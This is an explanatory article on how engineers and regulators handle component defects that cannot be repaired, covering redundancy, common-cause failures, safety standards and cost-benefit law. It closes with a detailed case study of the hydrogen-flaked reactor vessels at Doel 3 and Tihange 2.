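# Compensating for component defects that cannot be repaired: safeguards in engineering design

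## What it means to compensate for a defect

In engineering, compensating for a defect means leaving a known flaw in place and relying on safeguards outside the component for safety. Engineers can add a second unit that can do the same work, a monitor that switches the part off, or a steel enclosure. They can also lower the speed limit or require a yearly inspection.

A defect here is a lasting flaw that can make a component fail under some conditions. The way it fails (leaking, short-circuiting, giving a wrong output) is its failure mode. A safeguard is anything outside the flawed component that prevents, detects or contains its failures, or limits the harm they cause. Residual risk is the risk that remains with every safeguard in place. Engineers who want permission to run such a system often write a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is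 safe enough for a stated use.

Computer engineers have precise terms for the steps between a flaw and the harm it causes. The 2004 reference paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes the fault (the cause) from the error (a wrong internal state) and the failure (the point where the delivered service departs from the correct one). A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or operating condition activates it. The resulting error may or may not cause a failure. Compensating for a defect means interrupting this sequence somewhere after the fault.

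### Repair, redesign and ordinary redundancy

Repair removes a fault from one unit, while redesign removes it from every unit of that type. In practice, compensation differs from both in how long the fault remains. Avižienis and colleagues point out that maintenance crews often isolate a design fault with a workaround and remove it later. If the fault is never removed, or is removed only after decades, the crews have to rely on compensation. In *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) writes that every reliability analysis ends with this choice: if a design misses its target, the engineer turns to "redesign or compensating measures", which range from extra units and better diagnostics to more frequent inspection and gentler operating conditions.

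Ordinary redundancy is harder to tell apart, because the hardware can look the same. A Boeing 747 has four engines although it can fly fairly safely on one, and nobody regards the engines as defective; the extra ones insure against the occasional breakdown of a sound machine. Now take a pump whose bearings are known to seize in dusty air. A second pump beside it is compensation, and it helps only if its own bearings do not seize in the same dust. (Avižienis and colleagues use the word "compensation" more narrowly, for covering up an error with spare capacity as it arises. That is one safeguard among several.)

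### Why a known defect stays

Sometimes nobody can reach or replace the part, as with the hardware of a deep space probe after launch. In other cases, engineers cannot design out the cause because they have not found it. Lundteigen notes that plants often lack the time or resources to trace a failure to its source, so technicians repair the unit and the fault comes back.

A defect can also be impractical to repair because too many units are already in use. Chip makers keep finding design faults, called errata, after production has started and throughout a processor's life. By then the chips are in customers' machines, and the makers publish the faults in specification updates so that others can work around them.

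The strongest reason to compensate for a defect instead of repairing it is that nobody can make a sound version of the component. In the 1950s John von Neumann faced the problem of building a computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. In a 1956 paper, he proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's result. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the modern doctrine of redundancy to that paper. Large programs pose a similar problem today because in practice nobody removes every fault from them. So do learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers.

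Some safeguards compensate for defects that could have been designed out. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study of Norwegian oil and gas installations, describes a growing habit of adding instruments to make up for a lack of inherently safe design. One example is a system that keeps the pressure in a pipeline within what the pipe can withstand, where a stronger pipe would do the same job with no instruments to maintain.

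### Five kinds of safeguard

The least intrusive safeguard is to avoid the conditions that expose the defect. For example, a council can post a weight limit on a weak bridge, and the weakness doesn't matter as long as lorries obey the limit. Such operating limits work only if someone knows which conditions expose the defect and users comply.

Inspection monitors a defect without changing how the defective item is used. A homeowner with a crack in the wall marks its ends in pencil, writes the date beside them and looks again in spring. The value of inspection depends on how often it is done. If a device suffers hidden failures at a rate of λ per hour and a crew tests it every τ hours, a failure goes undiscovered for half an interval on average, so the device is out of action for about λτ/2 of the time. Lundteigen's example is a sensor with one hidden dangerous failure per million hours and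 a test once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The sensor is out of action for a fraction of about 0.00438 of the time, or 1 hour in 230, and testing every six months would halve that. However, the formula assumes that the test finds every hidden failure. If it finds only 85 to 95 percent of them, the rest remain until someone renews the part.

Masking uses duplicates of a component so that one can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a heavy sleeper with an unreliable alarm clock sets two. The weakness of this method is that one clock can stay broken for months while the sleeper thinks both work. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of the spare units, so practical designs add a way to detect failures.

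Detection with a fallback makes the failure visible. When a warning light shows that a tyre has gone flat, the driver fits the narrow spare, which is slower but gets the car home. The fallback is usually simpler than what it replaces. Vice's *Rock Climbing, Jet Planes, and the Delicate Art of Technological Redundancy* gives the example of an airliner's landing gear, which the crew can lower and lock using gravity alone. Engineers call the arrangement runtime assurance when the check runs continuously during operation and switches to the fallback before the system crosses a safety limit. Any detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure.

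Containment keeps a failure from spreading but does not prevent it. A tray under a leaky washing machine, for example, keeps the floor dry without stopping the leak. Containment also requires less knowledge than the other safeguards, because the owner does not need to know why the machine leaks, only how much water can come out and where it will go. Misjudging the extent or path of a failure can be fatal. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, even though the manufacturer had designed it to resist shrapnel.

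### Random failures and systematic faults

How well a safeguard compensates for a defect depends on the type of fault. Lundteigen takes her definitions from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instruments. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from degradation, such as fatigue or corrosion. A systematic failure results from a fault that already existed, recurs under the same conditions, and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedure. Her example is a smoke detector installed in the wrong place, which may never detect smoke even though it works perfectly. A second detector in the same place would do no better.

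Duplicating a computer protects against a broken wire or a bad chip, but not against a mistake in the program that both computers run. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, the software in a guidance computer produced a number too big for the system to handle, and the computer shut down. Its twin was running the same software on the same data and shut down within milliseconds of it. The rocket veered off course 39 seconds into the flight and broke up with four satellites on board.

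According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical channels (parallel units doing the same job) suit physical faults and elusive design faults that a retry can get past. A solid design fault, one that comes back every time, calls for channels with separate designs. Separate designs help less than one might hope, because in experiments, separately written programs have failed together far more often than would be expected by chance.

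A defect that engineers knowingly keep tends to be systematic, since it is usually present in every unit of the type, but the conventional mathematics suits random failures. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) is the 61508 Association's guide to the calculations behind IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It describes the accepted model, which assumes random hardware failures at constant rates, as a useful approximation. Manufacturers' failure rates leave out systematic faults, but Lundteigen expects these faults to be the largest contributor to failures in the field. She counts them in the failure rate unless someone can show that a particular fault is completely gone.

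### The arithmetic of layers

The case for adding layers rests on a rule of multiplication. Suppose that a safety channel fails on 1 demand in 100. If a second channel is just as good, and the failure of one has no bearing on the failure of the other, the chance that both fail on the same demand is the product of the two:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Engineers can reach this reliability without improving either component. Downer adds that they don't have to test the pair, and he regards this as a large part of the rule's appeal, because the rule lets them demonstrate far higher reliability than any laboratory test could.

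The trouble is the phrase "no bearing". Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, writes that complete independence is "rarely (probably never) justified". Channels share rooms, power supplies, designers and repair crews, and one event can disable several together. This is a common-cause failure. The usual correction is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause common to all the channels. With β = 0.1, a tenth of the failures are shared, and the sum goes as follows:

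- Shared failures, which take out both channels: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Separate failures of each channel: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
- Both channels failing separately on the same demand: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
- Total: 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1.1 in 1,000.

The pair is still about nine times less likely to fail than a single channel, but almost eleven times more likely to fail than the product rule predicts. Over nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from the shared part, so further identical channels reduce the total very little. A third brings it down only to 0.0010007. That figure is too high, because the model assumes that every common cause disables all the channels, which is reasonable for two but pessimistic for three or more. Lundteigen describes a Norwegian method that halves the shared part when any one of three channels is enough. Even so, the result is about 1 in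 2,000, compared with one in a million from plain multiplication.

Lundteigen calculates how often a complete safety function would fail, using an automatic shutdown with three sensors, one logic unit and two valves. If common causes are ignored, it fails on about 0.75 demands in 1,000. If 5 percent of sensor failures and 10 percent of valve failures have a common cause (the factor β), her figures add up to about 2.2 in 1,000, and more than half of that comes from the two valves failing together.

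All of this depends on knowing β, but common-cause failures are so rare that handbook values rely heavily on expert judgment. Lundteigen gives 1 to 10 percent as typical. Hauge and colleagues, including Lundteigen, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and estimated higher values, from 11 percent for pressure safety valves to 20 percent for fire dampers, compared with 5 to 7 percent in the earlier handbook. Of 44 hidden dangerous failures in fire dampers, 23 were part of common-cause events. The installations differed widely, and some had no such events for certain equipment, so the new values are rough averages. With β at 20 percent, the pair of channels above fails on about 2.1 demands in 1,000.

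Littlewood doubts that β is constant. A fixed β implies that improving each channel also reduces shared failures in the same proportion. If shared faults differ in kind from the others, the improvements may not remove them, and β would then rise as the channels improve. He found little hard evidence either way.

One approach is to look at the conditions under which components work. Suppose a plant has two similar pumps, either of which can cool it. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. For example, suppose that 1 demand in 100 comes in conditions so harsh that each pump fails half the time, and that in all other conditions each fails 1 time in 200. Each pump still fails on about 1 demand in 100 overall. But both fail together on about 1 in 400 (0.01 × 0.25, plus a small contribution from the other conditions), which is about 25 times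 the rate found by multiplying their overall failure rates. This happens even though the pumps fail independently within any given set of conditions. The more the stress varies, the less protection the second pump adds, and it adds none if some conditions make every pump fail and the rest make none fail.

On 24 June 1982, volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended below the ash cloud. The industry had thought the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

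The beta factor also leaves out failures that cause other failures. Zio (2025) distinguishes common-cause failures, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, from cascades, in which the loss of one component puts extra load on its neighbours, as in the 2003 blackout in the north-east of North America. He warns that leaving out either kind of dependent failure leads to a gross underestimate of risk.

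### What to ask of a safeguard

Avižienis and colleagues list the ways this kind of protection falls short: the component fails in a way the designers did not assume, failures they assumed were independent occur together, or the protective mechanism has its own faults. Each of these can be checked for in a particular case.

Whether a safeguard works depends on how well the engineers understood the ways a component can fail. A backup that takes over when a component stops sending output does not help if the component keeps sending plausible wrong values. Designers can assume the worst case, in which a component may give different wrong answers to different users, and will then be surprised less often. This requires more spare units and more complicated machinery, which can make the whole system less dependable than before.

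A safeguard may fail along with the component if they share features through which one cause can reach both. Lundteigen's list of these features, called coupling factors, is a good place to start when checking a safeguard. It includes the same model or version, the same heat and humidity, the same maintenance staff and procedures, and the same software logic. Landing gear that drops by its own weight is a good safeguard in this respect because gravity does not depend on the hydraulics.

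A safeguard can also introduce a new hazard. Extra units need sensors to monitor them and a mechanism to choose between them, and that mechanism can malfunction when everything else is working. Downer cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's finding that false indications from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system nearly set off nuclear wars. Engineers can't solve the problem by duplicating the mechanism, because something must then choose between the duplicates. Eventually the system must rely on a part with no backup. Downer quotes a 1993 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which acknowledged that the core mechanisms of fault-tolerant systems "just have to work correctly".

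## What standards and regulators require before a defect may stay

Safety standards rank safeguards below eliminating the hazard, because a safeguard can fail along with its component or create a new hazard. Military engineers, machine builders and chemical engineers largely agree on this ranking, but regulators differ much more on what an engineer must prove before leaving a hazard in place.

### The military order of precedence

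The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, covers military equipment of every kind, including software. The goal is always to eliminate a hazard if possible. Otherwise the programme manager has to reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, using five approaches that the department lists in decreasing order of effectiveness. Take an invented vehicle whose hydraulic fluid can catch fire if a hose leaks onto the hot engine:

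1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material: use a fluid that does not burn.
2. Alter the design to make an accident less likely or less severe: route the hose away from the engine.
3. Add engineered features or devices: fit an automatic extinguisher.
4. Provide warning devices: fit a fire alarm.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment: teach the crew to check the hose every morning.

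The order reflects how much has to go right when the hose leaks. A fluid that does not burn prevents a fire without anything else having to work. A rerouted hose does not have to switch on either, although the leaking fluid may still reach something hot. The extinguisher has to detect the fire and discharge after years of idleness, and it may have failed unnoticed since its last test. An alarm has the same weakness, and a person also has to hear it, understand it and act in time. The morning check depends on the crew remembering it and being willing to do it, and every new crew has to learn it. The department tells managers to avoid relying on this last group alone where an accident could kill or badly injure someone.

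The department's risk matrix also limits how far a safeguard can lower a hazard's risk level. Managers rate each hazard by severity and probability. The worst severity category, Catastrophic, includes any accident that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. A catastrophic hazard is rated High risk if the accident is likely to happen at some point in the item's life, and Serious if it is unlikely but possible. Even if the accident is so unlikely that it can be assumed never to happen (generally less than one in a million), the risk is still Medium. A safeguard can therefore bring the risk of a fatal accident down to Low only if it makes the accident less severe. The matrix also has a level called Eliminated, which managers may not assign on the basis of training, warnings or protective equipment, however good these are.

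Before anyone is exposed to the remaining risk, an official with the right authority has to accept it, and for Serious and High risks a representative of the users has to agree. If experience in service shows that the risk is higher than estimated, the official has to decide again whether to accept it, using the new figure.

The department amended the standard in September 2023 and may replace it. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The department's working group had options that included revising it and switching to a civilian standard.

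### Three steps for machines, and Kletz's case for inherently safer design

ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machines, has three steps: inherently safe design, safeguarding, and information for the user. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, gives lower voltages and harmless substances as examples of the first step, and points out that only this step can eliminate a hazard. The first step therefore covers the top two military steps, and guards and protective devices match the third. Warning lights, sirens and the manual all count as information because they need somebody to respond. The machine's owner is responsible for training and protective equipment, so these fall outside the designer's three steps.

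ISO 12100 also explains the order. Measures built into a machine tend to keep working, while guards break down and people bypass them. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive legally requires manufacturers to follow the order, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency.

The current edition dates from 2010. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that a vote on the second draft of the replacement edition failed in October 2025. A further draft followed in 2026, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) gave the German public until 14 September to comment. The contents list of one ISO draft still includes the three-step method.

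Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, made the best-known case for the first step in a 1978 article called *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. Four years earlier, a temporary pipe had failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, releasing a cloud of cyclohexane that exploded and killed 28 people. Kletz looked beyond stronger pipes and stricter procedures and asked why the works needed to hold so much flammable liquid. Only a small part of it reacted on each pass through the plant, and the rest went round again, so a more efficient reaction would have needed far less. He urged designers to use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, or handle it at lower temperatures and pressures. He also wanted simpler plants, which offer fewer chances for error.

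The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, strengthened his case. A pesticide plant released methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, and thousands of people died. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it, but none was in a condition to stop the release. The company stored the chemical for convenience, although it could have used it as fast as it made it. A struggling business is tempted to let safeguards lapse because they cost money every year, and designing a plant without the storage tank avoids the expense of maintaining safeguards for it.

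Inherently safer design has drawbacks. A smaller tank, for example, needs more deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto the road. Safer designs are also far cheaper to adopt before the plant is built, and by the time engineers discover a defect, the cheap options are usually no longer available.

### Equivalent safety in aircraft certification

In the United States, a new aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A design that misses a requirement can still qualify under *Issue of type certificate* (section 21.21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, last amended in February 2024) if the FAA finds that any provisions not met are "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, even if the design meets every requirement.

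The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), an order still in force, describes this process. The applicant must be unable to show literal compliance and must identify the compensating factors. The applicant and FAA staff debate the case in an issue paper. Before issuing the certificate, the FAA approves a memorandum that gives the public the technical reasons and records which features the finding depends on, so that later owners of the aircraft know what they must maintain. Without that record, a mechanic could remove a compensating feature years later, unaware of its purpose.

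AIN's *FAA high altitude airports* describes how the FAA dealt with aircraft that land at airports more than 8,000 feet above sea level. The rules normally limit cabin pressure to the equivalent of that altitude, but these aircraft have to exceed the limit because the cabin must match the air outside before anyone opens a door. The FAA dealt with them one at a time, through findings of equivalent safety, which mean that an aircraft meets the rule's purpose in another way. For airports at 14,000 feet or more, it granted exemptions, which released applicants from the rule on when oxygen masks drop automatically.

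Deciding what counts as equivalent is difficult. The FAA compares the design with the level of safety the regulations were meant to provide, but many regulations prescribe a feature without stating that level as a number. In those cases, the finding depends on engineering judgment. The applicant cannot argue that compliance would cost too much, because cost is not part of the test.

### Compensatory measures in nuclear plants

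In operating nuclear plants, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) call an imperfection a flaw if they can detect it without damaging the part, and a defect only if it exceeds the limits in the engineering code or in a code case that the NRC has approved. A flaw within those limits can stay. Belgian regulators also allowed two reactors to run with thousands of flaws in their pressure vessels after detailed analysis.

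When a problem casts real doubt on a piece of safety equipment, a senior operator on shift must decide whether it is operable, meaning able to do its safety job. The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019) allows only two answers, operable or inoperable. To call the equipment operable, the operator needs "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty. Equipment that has become more likely to fail can still be operable if the evidence supports a high degree of confidence that it will do its safety job.

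The operator must also assume that the accident the equipment is designed for will happen, so it can't justify a weak emergency pump by saying that nobody will ever need it. If the plant no longer has the minimum equipment its licence requires, the operator must shut the reactor down or take the remedial steps the licence permits, as the NRC's *Operability Guidance* explains.

A plant can use compensatory measures to keep equipment operable or make it operable again. For example, if the bearing of an emergency generator runs hot, the crew might read its temperature every hour so that they can act before the generator becomes inoperable. The NRC wants such measures to be simple and documented, and to disrupt the plant's operation as little as possible. If a measure involves a temporary change to the plant or its procedures, the plant also has to check what else the change affects, in case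 it creates a new hazard.

These interim measures last only until the plant completes the final corrective action. In that respect they are stricter than an equivalent-safety finding, which can last as long as the aircraft design. The final action is not always a repair; the NRC (2008), in guidance it has since replaced, listed a change to the plant's licensing basis "to accept an as-found condition" as one possible outcome. The 2019 rules on operability were still current in August 2026, according to a contents list from the NRC (2026).

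### "Reasonably practicable" in British law

British law lets employers consider cost when deciding whether to remove a risk. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires them to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway fell in, had already settled what that phrase means. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may leave the risk alone only if these are grossly disproportionate to it.

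The test is deliberately weighted towards safety. Employers must take a measure even if it costs somewhat more than it gains, and in court they have to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, usually speaks of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and treats this as the same test.

The HSE limits the weighing of cost against risk in two ways. It regards some risks as intolerable almost regardless of cost, with a rough threshold of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It also expects employers to follow established good practice first, and does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as a reason to fall short of it.

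To compare a risk with a cost, analysts put a value on preventing a death, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A plant relies on safeguards to compensate for a flawed component. Engineers estimate that the component and its safeguards will fail together once in 10,000 years and that such a failure would kill two people, an average of 0.0002 deaths a year. A sound replacement would cost £5 million and remove the risk for the plant's remaining 20 years.

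- Deaths averted: 0.0002 × 20 = 0.004.
- Value of averting them, at £2 million each: 0.004 × £2,000,000 = £8,000.
- Cost divided by benefit: £5,000,000 / £8,000 = 625.

Replacement costs 625 times what it gains, which is grossly disproportionate by any standard. The component can stay.

If the failure rate were really 400 times higher, replacement would avert 1.6 deaths, worth £3.2 million, and the ratio would fall to about 1.6. The HSE has never fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested about 3 for risks to workers and between 2 and 10 for risks to the public. At 1.6, the operator would have to replace the component. If the limit is 10, an error of about 63 times in the failure rate would reverse the decision.

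The failure rate could plausibly be wrong by far more than any other figure in the calculation. The quoted price of a replacement and the value placed on a life might each be out by a factor of two. Leaving out shared causes was enough to put the earlier failure estimate for three identical channels out by a factor of about 500. Boeing's estimate of the failure rate for the battery of its 787 airliner also proved far too low.

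A clean operating record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If failures occur at a constant rate and none has occurred in *T* years of operation, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/*T*. If five such components have each run for 15 years without a failure, they have 75 years of combined operation, and the limit is 3/75, or 0.04 failures a year. That is 400 times the estimate of one in 10,000, so this record cannot rule out the case in which the law would require replacement. To support the original estimate by experience alone, the operator would need about 30,000 years of combined operation without a failure. In practice the estimate has to rest on an argument about how the component fails and whether the safeguards would fail with it, and the ratio of 625 means very little if nobody understands the failure mode.

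### The advantage of being already built

Critics object that a test of this kind favours whatever already exists, so a company that builds cheaply and finds a flaw late faces an easier test than one that looked for it early. If the sound component would have cost only £20,000 more than the flawed one during design, the ratio would have been 2.5, and a regulator might well have insisted on the sound one. After construction the risk is the same, but the ratio is 625. The ratio rises further as the plant ages. With five years left to run, the benefit of replacement falls to £2,000 and the ratio reaches 2,500.

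The usual reply is that money already spent can't protect anyone, so the decision must depend on what can still be done. In the example, replacement would cost £1.25 billion for each death averted, and the same money would save many more lives elsewhere. Replacing a large component can also endanger the workers who do it. The HSE does, however, reject "reverse ALARP", the argument that an operator may remove an existing safeguard because the saving outweighs the extra risk.

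The reply is convincing for an old plant whose builders followed the good practice of their day. It is weaker where the builders could have known better, because a lenient test later rewards them for not looking for problems. Regulators can reduce that reward by being strict at the design stage, when a sound component is still cheap. They can also hold operators to their assumptions. For example, an operator who keeps a flawed component because the plant has only five years left should have to justify keeping it again before running the plant for a sixth.

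## Belgian reactor vessels with thousands of flaws, 2012 to 2023

In 2012, inspectors found thousands of crack-like flaws in the steel vessels around the cores of two Belgian nuclear reactors, Doel 3, near Antwerp, and Tihange 2, near Liège. Both reactors had about ten years left to run. Their operator, Electrabel, restarted them in June 2013, shut them again in March 2014, and won permission in November 2015 to run them until they were 40 years old. Belgium's regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), explained that last decision in *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015). The flaws stayed in the steel throughout, and the case for leaving them there rested mainly on calculation.

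### Why the vessel cannot be replaced or allowed to break

A reactor pressure vessel holds the nuclear fuel and the water that cools it. At Doel 3 and Tihange 2, the water is at about 300 °C and 155 times atmospheric pressure. Each vessel is 13 metres tall, weighs 330 tonnes and has steel walls up to 20 centimetres thick, with a few millimetres of stainless steel cladding on the inside. Electrabel had already replaced the steam generators at both plants, but the designers made no provision for replacing the vessel. According to FANC, the vessel's condition therefore determines how long the plant can run.

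If the vessel broke, the cooling water would escape and the core could melt. The emergency systems are not designed to cope with that. Safety studies leave the accident out on the grounds that strict design and manufacturing rules make it virtually impossible.

In *Quasi-laminar flaw indications* (2015), FANC's technical subsidiary, Bel V, explained that the steel has to be the best that industry can make because no further line of defence could limit the accident. Bel V called the flaws a "major deviation" from that standard and saw no way to restore the lost quality. Electrabel could show only that the vessels were still fit for use. Of the five kinds of safeguard described earlier, only operating limits and inspection were practical.

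### Hydrogen flakes

In June 2012, inspectors used ultrasound to check the Doel 3 reactor vessel for cracks just beneath its cladding, because a reactor at Tricastin in France had them. An ultrasound probe sends a pulse of sound into the steel, and any gap reflects part of it before it reaches the far side. The inspectors found no such cracks, but they did find thousands of flat flaws lying nearly parallel to the wall. A second scan in July, through the full thickness of the wall, revealed more of them deeper in. In September, inspectors found similar but fewer flaws at Tihange 2, whose vessel has the same design and construction.

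Hydrogen flaking most likely caused the flaws. Molten steel can dissolve more hydrogen than cold steel can hold. As a large forging cools below about 200 °C, the hydrogen gathers in narrow streaks rich in carbon and other elements, and small flat cracks open there. According to Bel V, flaking seems to occur above about 0.8 parts per million of hydrogen. The specification for these vessels allowed up to 1.7 parts per million in the ingots, although later heat treatment can remove some of the hydrogen.

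The number, shape, direction and location of the flaws fitted this explanation, but only cutting up a vessel could have proved it. In January 2013 nobody could say why these shells had flaked when similar parts from the same Dutch forge had not. Electrabel later pointed to the size of the ingots and their combined sulphur and hydrogen content.

### Why the count rose in 2014

FANC allowed the 2013 restart before Electrabel had fully tested its inspection method. FANC acknowledged that the only flaked component then available for such tests, VB395, was not fully representative of the vessels. VB395 was a steam generator shell that the French manufacturer Areva had rejected because of flakes.

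Engineers scanned a block of VB395, then cut it open and measured about 100 flakes directly. In February 2014 the comparison showed that the 2012 method had underestimated the size of a significant number of them. Electrabel corrected the sizing, lowered the threshold for reporting an echo and changed one of the probes, so that the inspection would also catch flakes tilted by up to 16 degrees. The new results for Doel 3, with sizes and densities for its lower core shell (one of the two rings around the fuel), were considerably worse:

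| Doel 3 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported in the vessel | 8,062 | 13,047 |
| Average size | 10.1 mm | 17.0 mm |
| Average density in affected zones | 5.0 per litre of steel | 6.4 per litre |
| Highest density | 25.8 per litre | 32.4 per litre |

The flaw count rose by 62 percent at Doel 3 and by about 60 percent at Tihange 2. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States, which later reviewed the case, gives a total of 16,196 flaws for the two vessels, leaving 3,149 for Tihange 2.

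The new method was more sensitive and merged some neighbouring flaws into single larger ones, so the increase was not evidence that the flaws had grown. When engineers analysed both scans using the 2012 thresholds, they found no new flaws and no change in the old ones. But the reactors had run for less than a year between the scans, which Bel V thought was too short to count as experimental proof.

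The vessels were nevertheless in a worse state than anyone knew when the reactors restarted. Bel V asked for a rough comparison that treated each flaw at Doel 3 as a separate circle. In the 2012 data, four flaws were between half the maximum acceptable size and the maximum, and none were larger. In the 2014 data, 17 were in that range and two were larger.

### Growth and fracture

A crack can destroy a vessel by growing slowly until it is too large, or by spreading suddenly under a heavy load. Electrabel considered fatigue from repeated heating, cooling and changes in pressure the only plausible mechanism for slow growth. It calculated that over each vessel's life no flaw would grow by more than 3.19 percent of its size at Doel 3, or 1.66 percent at Tihange 2. Bel V considered the Doel figure low but still significant. That figure fell to 0.2 percent when Electrabel dropped one pessimistic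 assumption about the stress on tilted flaws.

For sudden fracture, engineers compare the force driving a crack with the toughness of the steel. They express the driving force as a stress intensity factor:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress pulling the crack open, *a* is half the crack's width and Y accounts for its shape. The crack starts to spread when K reaches the toughness. Doubling the size of a crack raises K by about 41 percent, while doubling the stress doubles K.

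The direction of the flakes matters because it determines how much of the stress σ acts to open them. Pressure inside a vessel stretches the wall around its circumference and along its length. A flake parallel to the wall lies in line with this pull, so very little force opens it. Similarly, a lengthwise slit barely weakens a leather strap, but a cut across the strap can break it. The flakes are slightly tilted, so some of the stress does act to open them.

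Belgium applies the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In normal operation, the code limits K to the toughness divided by √10 (about 3.2), which determines the largest acceptable flaw. In a first screening, Electrabel passed only flaws and groups of flaws smaller than half that size. More than 99.75 percent passed. Engineers then modelled the rest in three dimensions, using more realistic shapes and including the effect of neighbouring flaws. The worst of these at Doel 3 reached 0.32 of the acceptable size. A separate calculation showed that, even with the flaws, the vessels would not collapse below 1.5 times their design pressure.

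The rule for grouping flaws deserves some suspicion. Two flakes close together can act as one larger crack, so the result depends on how far apart they must be to count separately. Electrabel rewrote the rule for the 2015 case to remove what it considered excessive caution, just after the flaws had turned out to be more tightly packed. But the new rule uses a better model, which treats pairs of flaws in three dimensions instead of two. After long discussions, Bel V accepted it, but only for the patterns of flaws in these two vessels. Angled ultrasound probes also found no significant cracks linking flakes at different depths.

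### The steel that was supposed to be representative

The toughness in this comparison falls over time. Vessel steel is tough when warm and brittle when cold, and neutrons from the core gradually raise the temperature below which it becomes brittle. Engineers track this change with a reference transition temperature, and a higher value means a more brittle vessel.

Electrabel had no flaked steel from either vessel to test. The samples set aside during manufacture came from parts of the forgings without flakes. In 2012 it therefore added 50 °C to the transition temperature predicted by the standard French formula:

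- 11 °C in case the steel around the flakes had started out less tough.
- 14 °C in case a crack would start more easily from a flake.
- 17 °C in case radiation affected this steel more strongly.
- 8 °C in reserve.

FANC accepted the 50 °C for the 2013 restart but asked Electrabel to check it afterwards on irradiated samples of flaked steel. In February 2014, samples of VB395 were irradiated in BR2, a Belgian research reactor, to a neutron dose equivalent to more than 40 years of operation in a power reactor. The first results, in March, showed that the samples had become far more brittle than predicted, even allowing for the extra 50 °C, and Electrabel shut down both reactors.

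The reactors had therefore run for about nine months on two assumptions, the flaw sizes and the 50 °C margin, that tests later showed to be wrong. FANC had decided that both tests could wait until after the restart.

A second round of irradiation that spring confirmed the result and showed that conditions in the test reactor had not caused it. Electrabel then looked for other flaked steel and found leftover material from KS02, a German vessel flange rejected in 1971. Electrabel had described KS02's flaws in 2012 as voids stretched during forging, but closer examination showed that they were hydrogen flakes. KS02 became no more brittle than predicted. In VB395, the steel between the flakes had deteriorated as much as the steel at their tips. FANC concluded that the flakes were probably not responsible and that VB395 was an outlier, though nobody found out what had made it so brittle.

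VB395 was chosen as a representative steel, then treated as an outlier after it gave an unwelcome result. The evidence for this change was limited. KS02 shows that flaked steel need not become unusually brittle, but not that the Belgian vessels were free of whatever had affected VB395. Bel V thought they probably were, but wrote that this claim lacked "a sound and well-reasoned demonstration". In particular, tests on unflaked steel from Doel 3 could not settle the matter for the most heavily flaked shells.

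Electrabel did not ask FANC to rely on the outlier argument alone. It replaced the flat 50 °C with a new formula:

Transition temperature = initial value + 10 °C for the uneven composition of the steel + normal effect of radiation + extra effect seen in VB395 + margin for uncertainty

The new formula assumes that the vessels are as sensitive to radiation as VB395, so it would not cover a vessel that was more sensitive. It is also less strict than the old formula where the neutron dose is low. The VB395 term increases with the dose, so the new formula predicts less embrittlement there than the flat 50 °C did.

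FANC asked nine international experts to review the approach, and eight accepted it. The ninth worried that the margins might be too small, partly because the steel in the flaked zones might have been less tough from the start. FANC partly agreed and sent the formula back in May 2015. Electrabel added the 10 °C term in response, and FANC accepted the revised version that summer.

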